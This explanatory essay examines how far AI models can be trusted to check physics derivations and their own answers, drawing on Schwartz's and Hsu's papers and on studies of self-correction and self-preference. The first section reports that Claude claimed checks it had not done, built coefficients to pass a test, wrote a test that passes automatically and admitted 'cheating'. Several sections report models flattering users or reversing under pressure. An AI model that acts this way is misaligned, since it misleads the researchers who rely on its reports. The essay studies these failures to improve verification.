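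Claude did not do some of the checks it reported. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas gave the right result when expanded as a series, it repeatedly wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. It had constructed some of these coefficients to satisfy the condition it was supposed to be testing. The draft also stated, without a derivation, that soft radiation raises C in proportion to the radiation's energy. When Claude worked this out from scratch, it found that the increase depends on the square of the momentum perpendicular to the plane of the three main particles.

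Schwartz concluded that Claude says "verified" when it hasn't checked, tends to stop looking after it finds one error, and under sustained pressure gives the answer he seems to want. He recommends asking it to recheck until it finds nothing new. This is a good way to find errors, but a clean final check is weak evidence that none are left, because Claude had already stopped finding errors while the factorization formula was still wrong.

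Other users have seen the same thing. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described models that oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult, or hard to check with a program. A long derivation in theoretical physics is usually all three.

### What exposed the errors

Claude had copied the factorization formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed this at first too, because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. He then told Claude in one short prompt that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated everything that depended on that function.

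Deriving a formula from first principles can expose one that merely looks familiar, because the derivation shows what actually follows from the definitions. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), the finished paper, explains why a borrowed jet function would not work. The standard jet function measures the total mass of a jet, but the C-parameter near the shoulder depends only on momentum perpendicular to the plane of the event, which required a function that nobody had calculated before.

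Schwartz also had to tell Claude which routine tests to run. One was renormalization group invariance. Splitting the calculation into parts introduces an arbitrary energy scale, μ, that has no physical meaning. Each part depends on μ, but the complete prediction must not, so the test compares how the parts change with μ and asks whether the changes cancel. If Q is the collision energy and c measures the distance above the shoulder, the largest contributions to the change are proportional to:

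ln(Q/μ) − 2 ln(Q√c/μ) + ln(Qc/μ) = 0

The three terms come from the hard function, the jet functions and the soft function. They cancel for any μ. If a mistake turned the 2 into a 1, the sum would vary with μ and the test would fail.

Another test, the fixed-order limit, expands the resummed formula back into a series and compares the first few terms with the ordinary calculation, which physicists can do without resummation. Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber had already worked out the coefficient of the squared logarithm at this shoulder. Claude's formula had to reproduce their value, which is 2C_F + C_A in the paper's notation, or 17/3 for the strong force. The paper also compares the predicted terms with EVENT2.

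Each of these tests revealed bugs in the equations or the code. Once Schwartz had told Claude what to do, it needed about five minutes for a test that might take a student two weeks. The tests worked because they compared Claude's results with something Claude had not chosen, such as a cancellation the theory requires or a number other physicists had found.

A badly designed test can pass automatically. In one program, Claude had multiplied the part of the ordinary result that grows near the shoulder by a resummation factor. Setting the factor to 1 gave back the same part, as it would have whatever the correct physics was. Claude admitted that it had "cheated".

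Schwartz found the rest by reading the paper section by section. The draft contained abandoned passages, inconsistent notation and guesses presented as derivations. A minor gap of this sort remains in the version dated 7 January 2026. To show that C can't exceed 3/4 for three particles, the paper writes C as a fraction and finds where the numerator is largest. But the denominator is largest at the same point, so the argument doesn't establish where the fraction is largest. The answer of 3/4 is still correct, so no test of the result could have revealed the gap.

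### Three checkers and a stray logarithm

During the week it took to get the results right, Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in far more detail than the paper needed, then gave the calculations to GPT and Gemini to check. The models caught one another's errors. GPT also solved the hardest integral, for the soft function, and Claude put the solution into the paper. Schwartz took it as a good sign when all three agreed.

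Still, Schwartz found a few places where all three models had missed the same terms. Calculations of this kind produce infinite quantities, which physicists remove, along with certain finite constants, using a convention called MS-bar. None of the models seemed able to apply it correctly, and they left in a stray log(4π). Schwartz noticed that Claude kept reverting to textbook conventions when the project used different ones. All three models presumably learned from many of the same textbooks, which may be why they made the same mistake.

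Even rare shared failures make a unanimous "yes" much weaker evidence. Suppose each model accepts 20% of wrong calculations. If their errors were independent, all three would accept only 0.8% of them. But if 5% of wrong calculations contain a mistake that none of the models can detect, all three will accept at least 5%, and the likelihood ratio of a unanimous "yes" can't exceed 20. These rates are invented, and Schwartz didn't count how often the models failed together.

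Schwartz considers the finished paper correct and a valuable contribution to quantum field theory, with a new factorization theorem and predictions that experiments can test. It went through 110 drafts in two weeks. He estimates it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. According to the paper, Claude did all the calculations and Schwartz validated them, and he accepts full responsibility for the content.

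### A draft that stays in view

Claude's double-checks may have failed partly because its own draft was in its context. A statement already in the context makes text that agrees with it more likely. With Schwartz's system of files, Claude didn't have to work in one enormous conversation, but it still read its old summaries before each task, so it could treat a mistake in a summary as an established result.

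In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how seeing its own first answer affects whether a model changes it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider, sometimes with advice supposedly from another model. It changed its choice 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first answer and 13.1% when they left it visible. When the answer was visible and there was no advice, it never changed its choice.

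When the researchers replaced the model's answer to a very easy question about even numbers with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. It also overreacted to criticism. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify. Claude behaved similarly with Schwartz, approving its own draft until he objected and then conceding at once. His objections were sound, but Claude might have conceded to a mistaken one too.

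Mistakes in the context can also cause new mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that errors in a model's earlier replies also spread into later ones in ordinary conversations. In one example, a model wrote correct code once its previous reply had been removed.

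Reasoning protects models less on harder problems. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models a wrong solution and told them to check it before writing their own. On 13 difficult competition problems from 2025, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 19%. GPT-5 fell only from 88% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong generally didn't restore their accuracy. In an arithmetic puzzle, the models' attempts were structurally closer to the wrong solution when they had seen it than when they hadn't.

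One possible remedy is to start a fresh context. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, clearly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, so its difference from the fresh review could be due to chance. The fresh reviews found 27% of the planted errors.

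Song first reported a clearer advantage for fresh sessions, but later excluded one run of the single reviews. A Claude session had recorded the results, and 92% of the error descriptions in that run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Song couldn't confirm that they came from real reviews, so the experiment may have included reviews that the model never carried out.

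### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also treat an error differently depending on whose it appears to be. To test this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. The simplest errors were of the type 1 + 1 = 3, and others came from longer mathematical solutions. The 14 open models in the main experiment had no special training in reasoning. They often corrected the user's error but let the same error stand in their own reply. Tsui defines the gap as:

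blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average blind spot was 64.5%, the figure Brilliant cites. This is a relative shortfall, though it is easily mistaken for the share of their own errors that models miss. If a model recovered from 60% of the errors in users' messages, for example, a blind spot of that size would mean it recovered from only 21% of the same errors in its own replies.

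The models had the knowledge to correct these errors, and adding just the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers without corrections. Training one model on 5,306 examples of written-out reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models already trained to reason had little or no blind spot, and some were slightly better at correcting their own errors.

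But Tsui had inserted the errors in this experiment, so the models hadn't made them. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have known enough to catch more, but the result suggests that attributing a model's mistakes to someone else won't get it to catch most of them. When GPT and Gemini checked calculations that Claude had written out, they couldn't resolve the log(4π) either.

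*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a mathematical theory of the blind spot, based on how an error's influence passes from one step of the computation to the next. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models, including reasoning models, rated the same code as more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn, especially if the code was wrong.

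Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no such bias when they showed models a specific correction. A program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction, such as "write only in capitals", and that an edit would fix it. The model that had written the draft rejected the edit 15.3% of the time, compared with 20.4% for a different model seeing the draft for the first time. The difference could be due to chance, and the study covered only mid-range models and simple instructions. Still, the result fits what happened with the factorization formula, which Claude readily replaced once Schwartz told it where the error was.

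### When a second look helps

For some years the standard reference on self-correction was a 2024 conference paper by Jie Huang and colleagues. They found that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and found average gains in every kind of task they tried. The size of the gain depended heavily on how easy it was to check an answer.

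One task was to set a list of variables to true or false to make a long logical formula true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by going through the formula. On a second look, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 74% of its wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the same model corrected 12% of its wrong answers and changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose slightly, from 11% to 13.5%, because so few of its first answers were right.

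Schwartz's project contained work of both kinds. Claude did well at checking whether the dependence on μ cancels, which is easy once someone thinks to ask. Whether a factorization formula describes the right physical system is closer to a question of expert knowledge, and Claude's repeated approval was weak evidence that it did.

Models have become much better at theoretical physics since then. In September 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reported that Claude had completed a particle physics calculation that von Hippel had set as a challenge a month earlier because it seemed out of reach. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of a set of unpublished research problems, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. Physicists had already solved those problems, so they could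 mark the model's answers. Someone who gives the same model a new problem has no answer key and still has to find out whether the model got it wrong.

Schwartz has since changed how he works. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), he describes looking for problems that suit the model, which led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude found uses for such calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first the results were often technically correct but of little scientific interest, so Schwartz brought in specialists from those fields to steer the work towards questions they cared about.

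## GPT-5's criterion in quantum theory: a correct calculation for the wrong question

Schwartz caught Claude's mistakes by comparing its results with things Claude had not chosen. In late 2025 another physicist published a paper whose central equation had passed all his checks. Critics accepted the equation but argued that it didn't answer the paper's question.

Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University, had been testing how well language models understood his work. One test used *Locality and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Ho and Hsu, 2014), which argues that certain changes to quantum theory would link distant objects almost instantly. GPT-5 summarised the paper well, then offered to rework the problem in an older and less familiar formulation of the theory. Hsu agreed, and within seconds GPT-5 produced the equation at the centre of *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear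 Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), which the journal Physics Letters B accepted after peer review.

In his announcement, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu said he thought this was the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI. Greg Brockman of OpenAI promoted it. In the journal article, Hsu said only that he used AI models, mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work. He explained the idea's origin in a companion article.

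### What the paper tries to decide

Quantum mechanics describes a system by its state, which gives the probability of each possible measurement result. The state changes over time according to Schrödinger's equation, and the Hamiltonian, an expression for the system's energy, determines how. In the standard theory the Hamiltonian doesn't depend on the state. This makes the theory linear, which means that adding two solutions of the equation gives another solution. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg asked whether the linearity is exact or only a very good approximation. He considered extra energy terms that do depend on the state, such as:

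N = λ⟨O⟩O

Here O is a measurable quantity, ⟨O⟩ is its average value in the current state, and λ is a constant that sets the size of the effect.

Hsu's paper examines which changes of this kind conflict with relativity. Observers who move relative to one another disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment, so there are many equally good ways to slice spacetime into successive moments. A theory's predictions must not depend on the slicing, a requirement physicists call foliation independence. In the 1940s, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger developed a formulation that moves a slice forward at one place at a time. Suppose x and y are points on a slice, too far apart for light to travel between them. Moving the slice forward at x and then at y must give the same state as doing so in the reverse order.

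In the standard theory this works if [H(x), H(y)] = 0, where H(x) is the energy density at x and [A, B] stands for AB − BA, the difference that the order of two operations makes. Physicists normally assume that the order never matters for measurable quantities at two such points, and they call this microcausality. GPT-5 worked out what the condition becomes when the energy also contains a state-dependent term N:

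[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_yN(x) − δ_xN(y)) = 0

Here i is the square root of −1, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and δ_yN(x) is the change in the extra term at x when the slice moves forward at y. δ_yN(x) appears because N depends on the state, which changes when the slice moves.

Hsu applied this equation as a criterion to several theories. Weinberg's term passes if microcausality holds, because the extra term at x depends only on an average at x, which nothing done at y can change. A spread-out version, in which the term at x depends on averages at many other places at the same moment, fails. Hsu also tested a 2022 attempt by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran to make a nonlinear theory respect relativity. In their model, the extra term at x depends only on averages at earlier points from which light could have reached x. Hsu found that it fails too, because the pasts of x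 and y overlap.

Weinberg's theory passed GPT-5's criterion even though Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown in the early 1990s that theories of its kind allow signals faster than light. Hsu therefore argues that microcausality itself breaks down in a nonlinear theory. In the standard theory, the same mathematical operation carries every state forward in time and preserves microcausality. In a nonlinear theory the operation depends on the state, so Hsu saw no guarantee that microcausality would be preserved.

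### The case for Generate-Verify

Hsu calls his procedure Generate-Verify. One model proposes a research step, and a separate instance, or a different model, checks it for mistakes. On his podcast, Hsu gave an example of a verifier prompt that calls the model a world-class theoretical physicist and tells it to "review each equation and each reasoning step". He repeats the cycle and watches whether the models converge on one answer. He worked mainly with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds.

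This is a much better procedure than asking one chatbot whether it is sure, because the verifier starts without the conversation that produced the claim and the models come from different companies. *How useful is AI for research?* (Hsu, 2026) argues that different systems fail in different ways, so a second one can offset some of the first one's errors. Hsu's best evidence is work by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their procedure of repeated checking and refinement solved five of the six problems, using models that typically solved only one without it.

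The procedure also gave a useful warning during Hsu's own project. The models suggested using theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, a field Hsu didn't know well. When he passed the suggestion from model to model, one called it fruitful, the next called it wrong, and they never agreed. Hsu studied the subject and concluded that the suggestion was a dead end, because a nonlinear theory probably violates the axioms behind those theorems. He treats persistent disagreement among models as a strong sign of a problem, and agreement as a weaker sign that a result is right.

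Hsu says the models should not be the final judge, and he checked the calculations himself. He has also warned that people without deep expertise, including many PhD students, will use these tools to produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output".

When Hsu asked the models to apply the criterion to Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, GPT-5 gave the answer that he later published, while Gemini and Qwen-Max gave different ones. After several rounds, both agreed with GPT-5. This episode is harder to interpret because they may have found their own mistakes or may have accepted GPT-5's derivation because it was stated confidently, and the final agreement looks the same either way. At the end, Hsu gave the work to Co-Scientist, a research system from Google DeepMind, which also agreed with the results.

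### Alice, Bob and an energy term that switches on

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, first criticised the paper as unnecessary. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (Oppenheim, 2025), he wrote that Gisin and Polchinski had settled the question 35 years earlier, and that he had no reason to doubt the mathematics. On 7 December, after a closer look, he added that the criterion tested for something else. Two days later he set out the objection in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025).

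A theory is local in the relevant sense if the energy density at each point depends only on what is at that point. Oppenheim considered ordinary linear theories alongside the nonlinear ones in Hsu's paper:

| | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes | Passes (Weinberg's term) |
| Nonlocal | Fails | Fails (the spread-out version; Kaplan and Rajendran) |

The two columns are the same. Whether a theory passes depends on whether it is local, and making it nonlinear changes nothing. In particular, Weinberg's theory passes although it allows signals faster than light.

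Oppenheim shows what the criterion leaves out with two entangled particles, meaning particles that share a single state, so that measuring one can reveal something about the other. Alice has one and Bob, far away, has the other. Each particle has a spin that a vertical measurement finds to be either up or down. In the state Oppenheim chose, each result has a probability of one half, but the two particles always give opposite results. Let Z be +1 for up and −1 for down, and suppose that the energy of Bob's particle contains a Weinberg term:

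H_B = λ⟨Z⟩Z

Before anyone measures, Bob's particle is as likely to be up as down, so ⟨Z⟩ is 0 and the term is 0. Then Alice measures her particle and finds it up. Bob's particle is now certain to be down, so ⟨Z⟩ is −1 and the term becomes −λZ. Alice's measurement has changed the energy term in Bob's laboratory instantly, however far away he is.

Bob wouldn't notice in this case, because the term has no visible effect on a spin that points straight up or down. But Alice can tilt her detector by 45 degrees. Bob's spin then points one way or the other along the tilted axis, and the term makes it rotate about the vertical. The two possibilities rotate in opposite directions, because ⟨Z⟩ is positive for one and negative for the other. After a quarter turn, both lean towards the same side. If Bob measures his spin along that sideways direction, he gets a positive result 85% of the time, compared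 with 50% if Alice has done nothing. With a few dozen pairs of particles, he could tell whether she had made her measurements long before a light signal from her could reach him.

The criterion compares two orders of moving a slice forward, and it doesn't include measurements. Anything Alice does to her particle without measuring it, such as rotating its spin with a magnet, leaves Bob's ⟨Z⟩ at 0, so by this criterion nothing that happens at her end affects his.

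### Replies, and a year of further argument

Hsu replied in the comments under Oppenheim's post that physicists still propose nonlinear theories, and that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory fails the new criterion even though they believe it escapes Gisin's argument. He suggested that the criterion might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. On his podcast he called it "necessary but not sufficient", meaning that a theory that fails is in trouble, but one that passes may still have other problems.

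That is a reasonable defence of the equation, but it doesn't support the paper's main conclusion that nonlinear changes generally violate the condition. For Weinberg's theory, that conclusion depends entirely on the claim that microcausality breaks down.

Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, took a position between the two. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, he called the central idea neat and said he would be quite impressed if one of his graduate students had thought of it. He agreed with Oppenheim about what the criterion detects, but he thought a test that could rule out Kaplan and Rajendran's model would be useful even if it missed others. He considered the argument against microcausality unproven and probably wrong. He also raised a problem that Oppenheim hadn't. In the 1990s Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that in more than two spacetime dimensions, evolution between arbitrary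 slices generally has no consistent description of the usual kind, even for the simplest quantum field, so the equation GPT-5 started from may not be well defined. Hsu answered that their result concerns evolution between distant slices, whereas his criterion concerns tiny changes to a single slice.

In February 2026, Lajos Diósi of the Wigner Research Center for Physics in Budapest went further, arguing in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (Diósi, 2026) that microcausality survives. The operation that carries the state forward depends on the starting state, but once that state is fixed, it is an ordinary operation of the kind that preserves microcausality. Weinberg's theory therefore passes the criterion outright. Hsu had supported his argument with the instant entanglement he and Ho found in 2014, but Diósi points out that the nonlinear term in that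 work was already nonlocal. Diósi later gave a more general proof in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (Diósi, 2026).

Diósi and Oppenheim differ over what "compatible with relativity" should mean, which doesn't affect the algebra. Oppenheim says that Weinberg's theory violates relativity because it allows faster-than-light signals. Diósi agrees that it allows them but says that the theory is still covariant, because its equation of motion has the same form for every slicing of spacetime. If "compatible" means covariant in this narrow sense, GPT-5's criterion is the right test, but the paper draws the wrong conclusion from it. If it means that faster-than-light signals are impossible, the paper's conclusion is the usual one, but the criterion doesn't support it.

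The result for Kaplan and Rajendran's model, which Kajuri thought potentially the most important in the paper, is now less secure too. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (Fedida and Kent, 2026) develops a nonlinear theory of gravity in which the energy at x likewise depends on the state of things in x's past. In that theory the extra part of the condition vanishes, because moving the slice forward at y cannot change anything in the past of x. The same reasoning would seem to apply to Kaplan and Rajendran's model if its averages are the values at those earlier points. Hsu's calculation treats them as if a later change at y could still alter them. If this is a mistake, it is in the step where Gemini and Qwen-Max first disagreed with GPT-5 and then agreed.

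Fedida and Kent also write that later work rebutted the argument that nonlinear theories typically violate the condition, and that what matters is whether the energy density is local. Their theory avoids faster-than-light signals by changing an assumption about measurement. When Alice measures, the local state that acts on Bob's particle changes only after light from her laboratory could have reached him. So Gisin's argument, which Oppenheim treats as settling the matter, depends on an assumption that physicists can question.

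### Two agreements from the same models

Oppenheim asked three leading models of the time, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to review Hsu's paper. None of them identified the criterion as a test for locality. Gemini called the paper a breakthrough, but reversed its assessment as soon as Oppenheim mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 did better, stating without help that the paper contributed nothing new. When Oppenheim explained the flaw, the models accepted it, and GPT-5.1 called his challenge "exactly the right one".

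The models' first verdict is weak support for the paper because they gave it to a paper with the flaw. Three models and one paper are too few to estimate a false acceptance rate, but the result suggests the rate is high for errors of this kind.

Their second verdict is weak support for Oppenheim. It would be good evidence if the models accepted sound objections and rejected unsound ones, but he doesn't report giving them an unsound one. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model overreacted to contrary advice, which is a reason to expect that these models would have accepted some unsound objections too. Oppenheim's objection is persuasive because anyone can follow what happens to Bob's energy term, and it would be just as persuasive if GPT-5.1 had rejected it.

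Oppenheim describes a similar experience with a paper by Aziz and Howl in Nature, which claims that classical gravity can entangle particles. He and his colleagues believe the paper contains at least two significant mistakes. He says a model that reads it is likely to praise it. When he told a model that there were at least two mistakes, it couldn't find them, but when he supplied his group's critique, it agreed that the paper was fatally flawed. His earlier prompt had already made clear that he wanted criticism, so a tendency to please users can't explain why the model found nothing. It seems to have been unable to find the mistakes by itself, so its later agreement added little support to the critique.

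The models may also have agreed because they worked through the example of Alice and Bob and saw that it was right. Recognising a good objection is often easier than thinking of one. But a user who sees only the words "exactly the right one" can't tell such agreement from deference. Giving the same model a few plausible but mistaken objections would help to distinguish them.

### Checking the steps and checking the question

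A theoretical claim can be wrong even if every line of its derivation follows from the one before. Its assumptions may not hold in the situation it describes, or the derivation may use a word such as "local" or "covariant" in two senses. The final formula may also be correct but measure something other than what the author intended. Mathematicians have the same problem when they check proofs with software, because the formal statement may not match the theorem they meant to prove.

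This limits how much checking the steps more carefully can help. Suppose half of all false claims in a field contain a faulty step, and the other half have sound steps but answer the wrong question. A verifier that catches every faulty step and accepts everything else still accepts 50% of false claims, so its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of at most 2. Five such verifiers from five companies would do no better. The proportions are invented, but the example shows why evidence from the Mathematical Olympiad doesn't carry over completely to research. In a competition, someone else has already written the question, so a correct, complete derivation nearly always answers it.

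Hsu's verifiers received a text that already explained what the equation was for, along with an instruction to examine the equations and the reasoning. Someone who follows that instruction has little reason to ask whether a linear theory might also fail the criterion. The framing predates the paper. When GPT-5 first offered to do the calculation, before it had derived anything, it said the result would show why nonlinear evolution "cannot remain foliation independent without collapsing back to linear dynamics". For Weinberg's term, the calculation then gave the opposite answer, and the paper reached the expected conclusion only by adding an argument about microcausality.

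Weinberg's theory could have served as a test of the criterion. Physicists had known for 35 years that the theory allows faster-than-light signals, so it should have failed a criterion meant to detect conflicts with relativity. The paper reports that the theory passes, cites Gisin and Polchinski, and treats the mismatch as a reason to doubt microcausality, though it could equally have been a reason to doubt the criterion. That second possibility is easier to see if the author decides beforehand what result would count against the claim.

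A verifier can avoid some of the framing if it doesn't see the claim at first. Hsu could have given a model the equation without the paper, along with a list of theories that included some linear nonlocal ones, and asked which of them satisfy it. The question requires only the kind of algebra the models were good at, and the correct answer would have been Oppenheim's table. Nobody seems to have tried this, so it might not have worked. But the models would have been calculating a result themselves, whereas in a review they judge somebody else's.

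### The referee passed it too

A human referee also approved the paper, so none of this is peculiar to language models. The referee read it closely enough to make a good suggestion, testing Kaplan and Rajendran's model, but that suggestion took the criterion for granted. Oppenheim knew the earlier work well and still needed a second look. In *Theoretical Physics Slop* (Woit, 2025), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit observes that the paper isn't obviously nonsense and that an expert needs some effort to find the flaws.

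In the comments there, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that hundreds if not thousands of peer-reviewed papers have the same fault. She said that people who write about the foundations of quantum mechanics regularly confuse nonlocality with nonlinearity and locality with causality, and she doubted that GPT-5's work was any worse than the average publication in the field. If she is right, a referee's approval is also weak evidence against this kind of error, and those papers may help explain GPT-5's error, since it learned physics partly from them.

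The critics also used language models. Oppenheim had Claude Opus 4.5 polish his manuscript and simulate a round of peer review, and Diósi thanks an AI assistant for helpful discussions in his second paper. Oppenheim's advantage over the referee and the verifiers was apparently his starting point. He began with Gisin's result about entangled particles and looked for it in the new criterion, but it wasn't there. The models had almost certainly been trained on Gisin's and Polchinski's work, and Hsu's paper cites both, so the models didn't lack the information.

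Once the paper was published, people like Oppenheim, Kajuri and Diósi could approach it from their own directions, and the first of them found the problem within days of Hsu's announcement. Few papers get that much attention, but this one was famous because of GPT-5. Woit expects that there will soon be far more papers like it than the available experts can read.

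## A controlled test: do models accept their own mistakes?

In the cases so far, several things could have led a model to approve a false claim. Allan Brooks hoped for a yes, Claude was reading its own draft, and the models that reviewed Hsu's paper had just read his explanation of what the equation was for. An experiment can remove such causes and test whether the approval stops. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage* with six small models that read images as well as text. With no conversation and no hopeful user, the models still accepted most of their own wrong answers.

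### A frozen answer and a fresh context

The questions came from five public collections of medical images. An item might show a chest X-ray and ask which organ is abnormal, or show a tissue sample and ask what disease it comes from. Each model answered every question once, and the researchers kept that answer fixed. Then, in a fresh context, they gave the same model the image, the question and the "proposed answer", and asked it to judge the answer correct or incorrect. They call this procedure VeriMap.

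Every question had a reference answer, which the verifier never saw. A separate language model marked each answer against the reference, and a human expert agreed with 98 of 100 sampled marks.

The verifier's context contains no earlier conversation, praise or sign of what anybody wants to hear, so none of these can explain a wrong acceptance. Nothing in it shows that the answer is the model's own, either, and VeriMap puts the proposed answer in the user's message from the start. Tsui found that whose turn a text appears in can matter: text in a model's own turn produces a distinctive pattern of internal activity, and shifting that pattern towards the one for a user's text made two small models correct more mistakes. The remaining possible causes of a wrong acceptance are the weights, which are the same for the answer and the verdict, and perhaps a habit of agreeing with whatever someone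 proposes.

### What the verdicts were worth

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Overall, 48.5% of their verdicts were wrong, about the same as if they had flipped a coin. In 27 of the 30 combinations of a model and a collection, the model accepted wrong answers more often than it rejected right ones.

A likelihood ratio also requires the true acceptance rate. Jin and colleagues don't print it, but it follows from the balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the right answers that a verifier accepts and the wrong answers that it rejects. Qwen3-VL, the largest of the six models, had a balanced accuracy of 56.9%. It accepted 56.5% of wrong answers, so it rejected 43.5% of them, which gives:

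true acceptance rate = 2 × 56.9% − 43.5% = 70.3%

The likelihood ratio is therefore 70.3/56.5, or 1.24. A "yes" from Qwen3-VL would raise the probability that a claim is true from 10% to 12.1%, slightly less than a "yes" from the invented lenient verifier in the astronomer's case would. Across the six models, the ratio ranges from 1.06 to 1.38. HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model, has the lowest ratio, having accepted 97.2% of right answers and 91.9% of wrong ones.

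One follow-up test shows that some verdicts depended little on the answer. The researchers took 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted and replaced each with a different answer to the same question. Phi-4 also accepted the replacement in 187 cases, including 63 of the 68 where one answer was "yes" and the other was "no".

In another test, the researchers replaced each image with the most similar one in the same collection. The models still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 80% of the right ones. The swap reduced their acceptance of wrong answers only a little more than that of right ones, so whatever they were relying on did not distinguish the two very well. This doesn't prove that they ignored the image, because a similar image may well show the same thing.

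### Whose mistakes the models accept

A verifier that accepts 71% of its own wrong answers may accept other models' wrong answers just as often. To test this, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge one another's wrong answers and their own, without saying which model had written each one. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. A general tendency to agree would affect all six models' answers equally. The statistical analysis also allowed for some verifiers accepting more answers overall and for some models' mistakes being more convincing.

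All six models were still more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes, a pattern the researchers call own-error dependence. The adjusted odds ratios ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu to 8.53 for MedGemma. These ratios compare odds, not probabilities. If a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers (odds of 1.5 to 1), an odds ratio of 2.32 means it would accept comparable mistakes of its own 78% of the time (odds of about 3.5 to 1). An odds ratio of 8.53 means it would accept them 93% of the time.

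One possible cause is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output more highly than other judges do, whether or not the output is correct. Current models still show it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the names hidden. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was almost three places. Revealing the names made the effect slightly smaller, so the models were probably responding to a familiar style or to a shared idea of what a good answer contains. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whose rankings were more accurate.

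Jin and colleagues checked how much of own-error dependence could be self-preference by repeating the comparison with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The models accepted their own right answers about 10 percentage points more often than other models' right answers, and their own wrong answers about 18 points more often than other models' wrong answers. Self-preference therefore seems to account for a good part of the effect, with an additional effect for wrong answers. That additional effect was 26 points for Gemma-4 but about zero for MedGemma, the model with the highest odds ratio, so MedGemma's result may reflect only self-preference.

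### A preference, or a question the model can't answer

Differences in the questions may explain much of this. A model's own wrong answers are all to questions it got wrong, while other models' wrong answers include many to questions it can answer, where it will easily notice the mistake. It could therefore seem to favor its own answers even if authorship had no influence on its judgment.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions that a judge model had answered wrongly, or worse than a competitor, and had it choose between its own answer and the better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a third model's equally unsuccessful answer to the same question. If the judge favoured its own answers, it should have chosen the third model's answer less often than its own.

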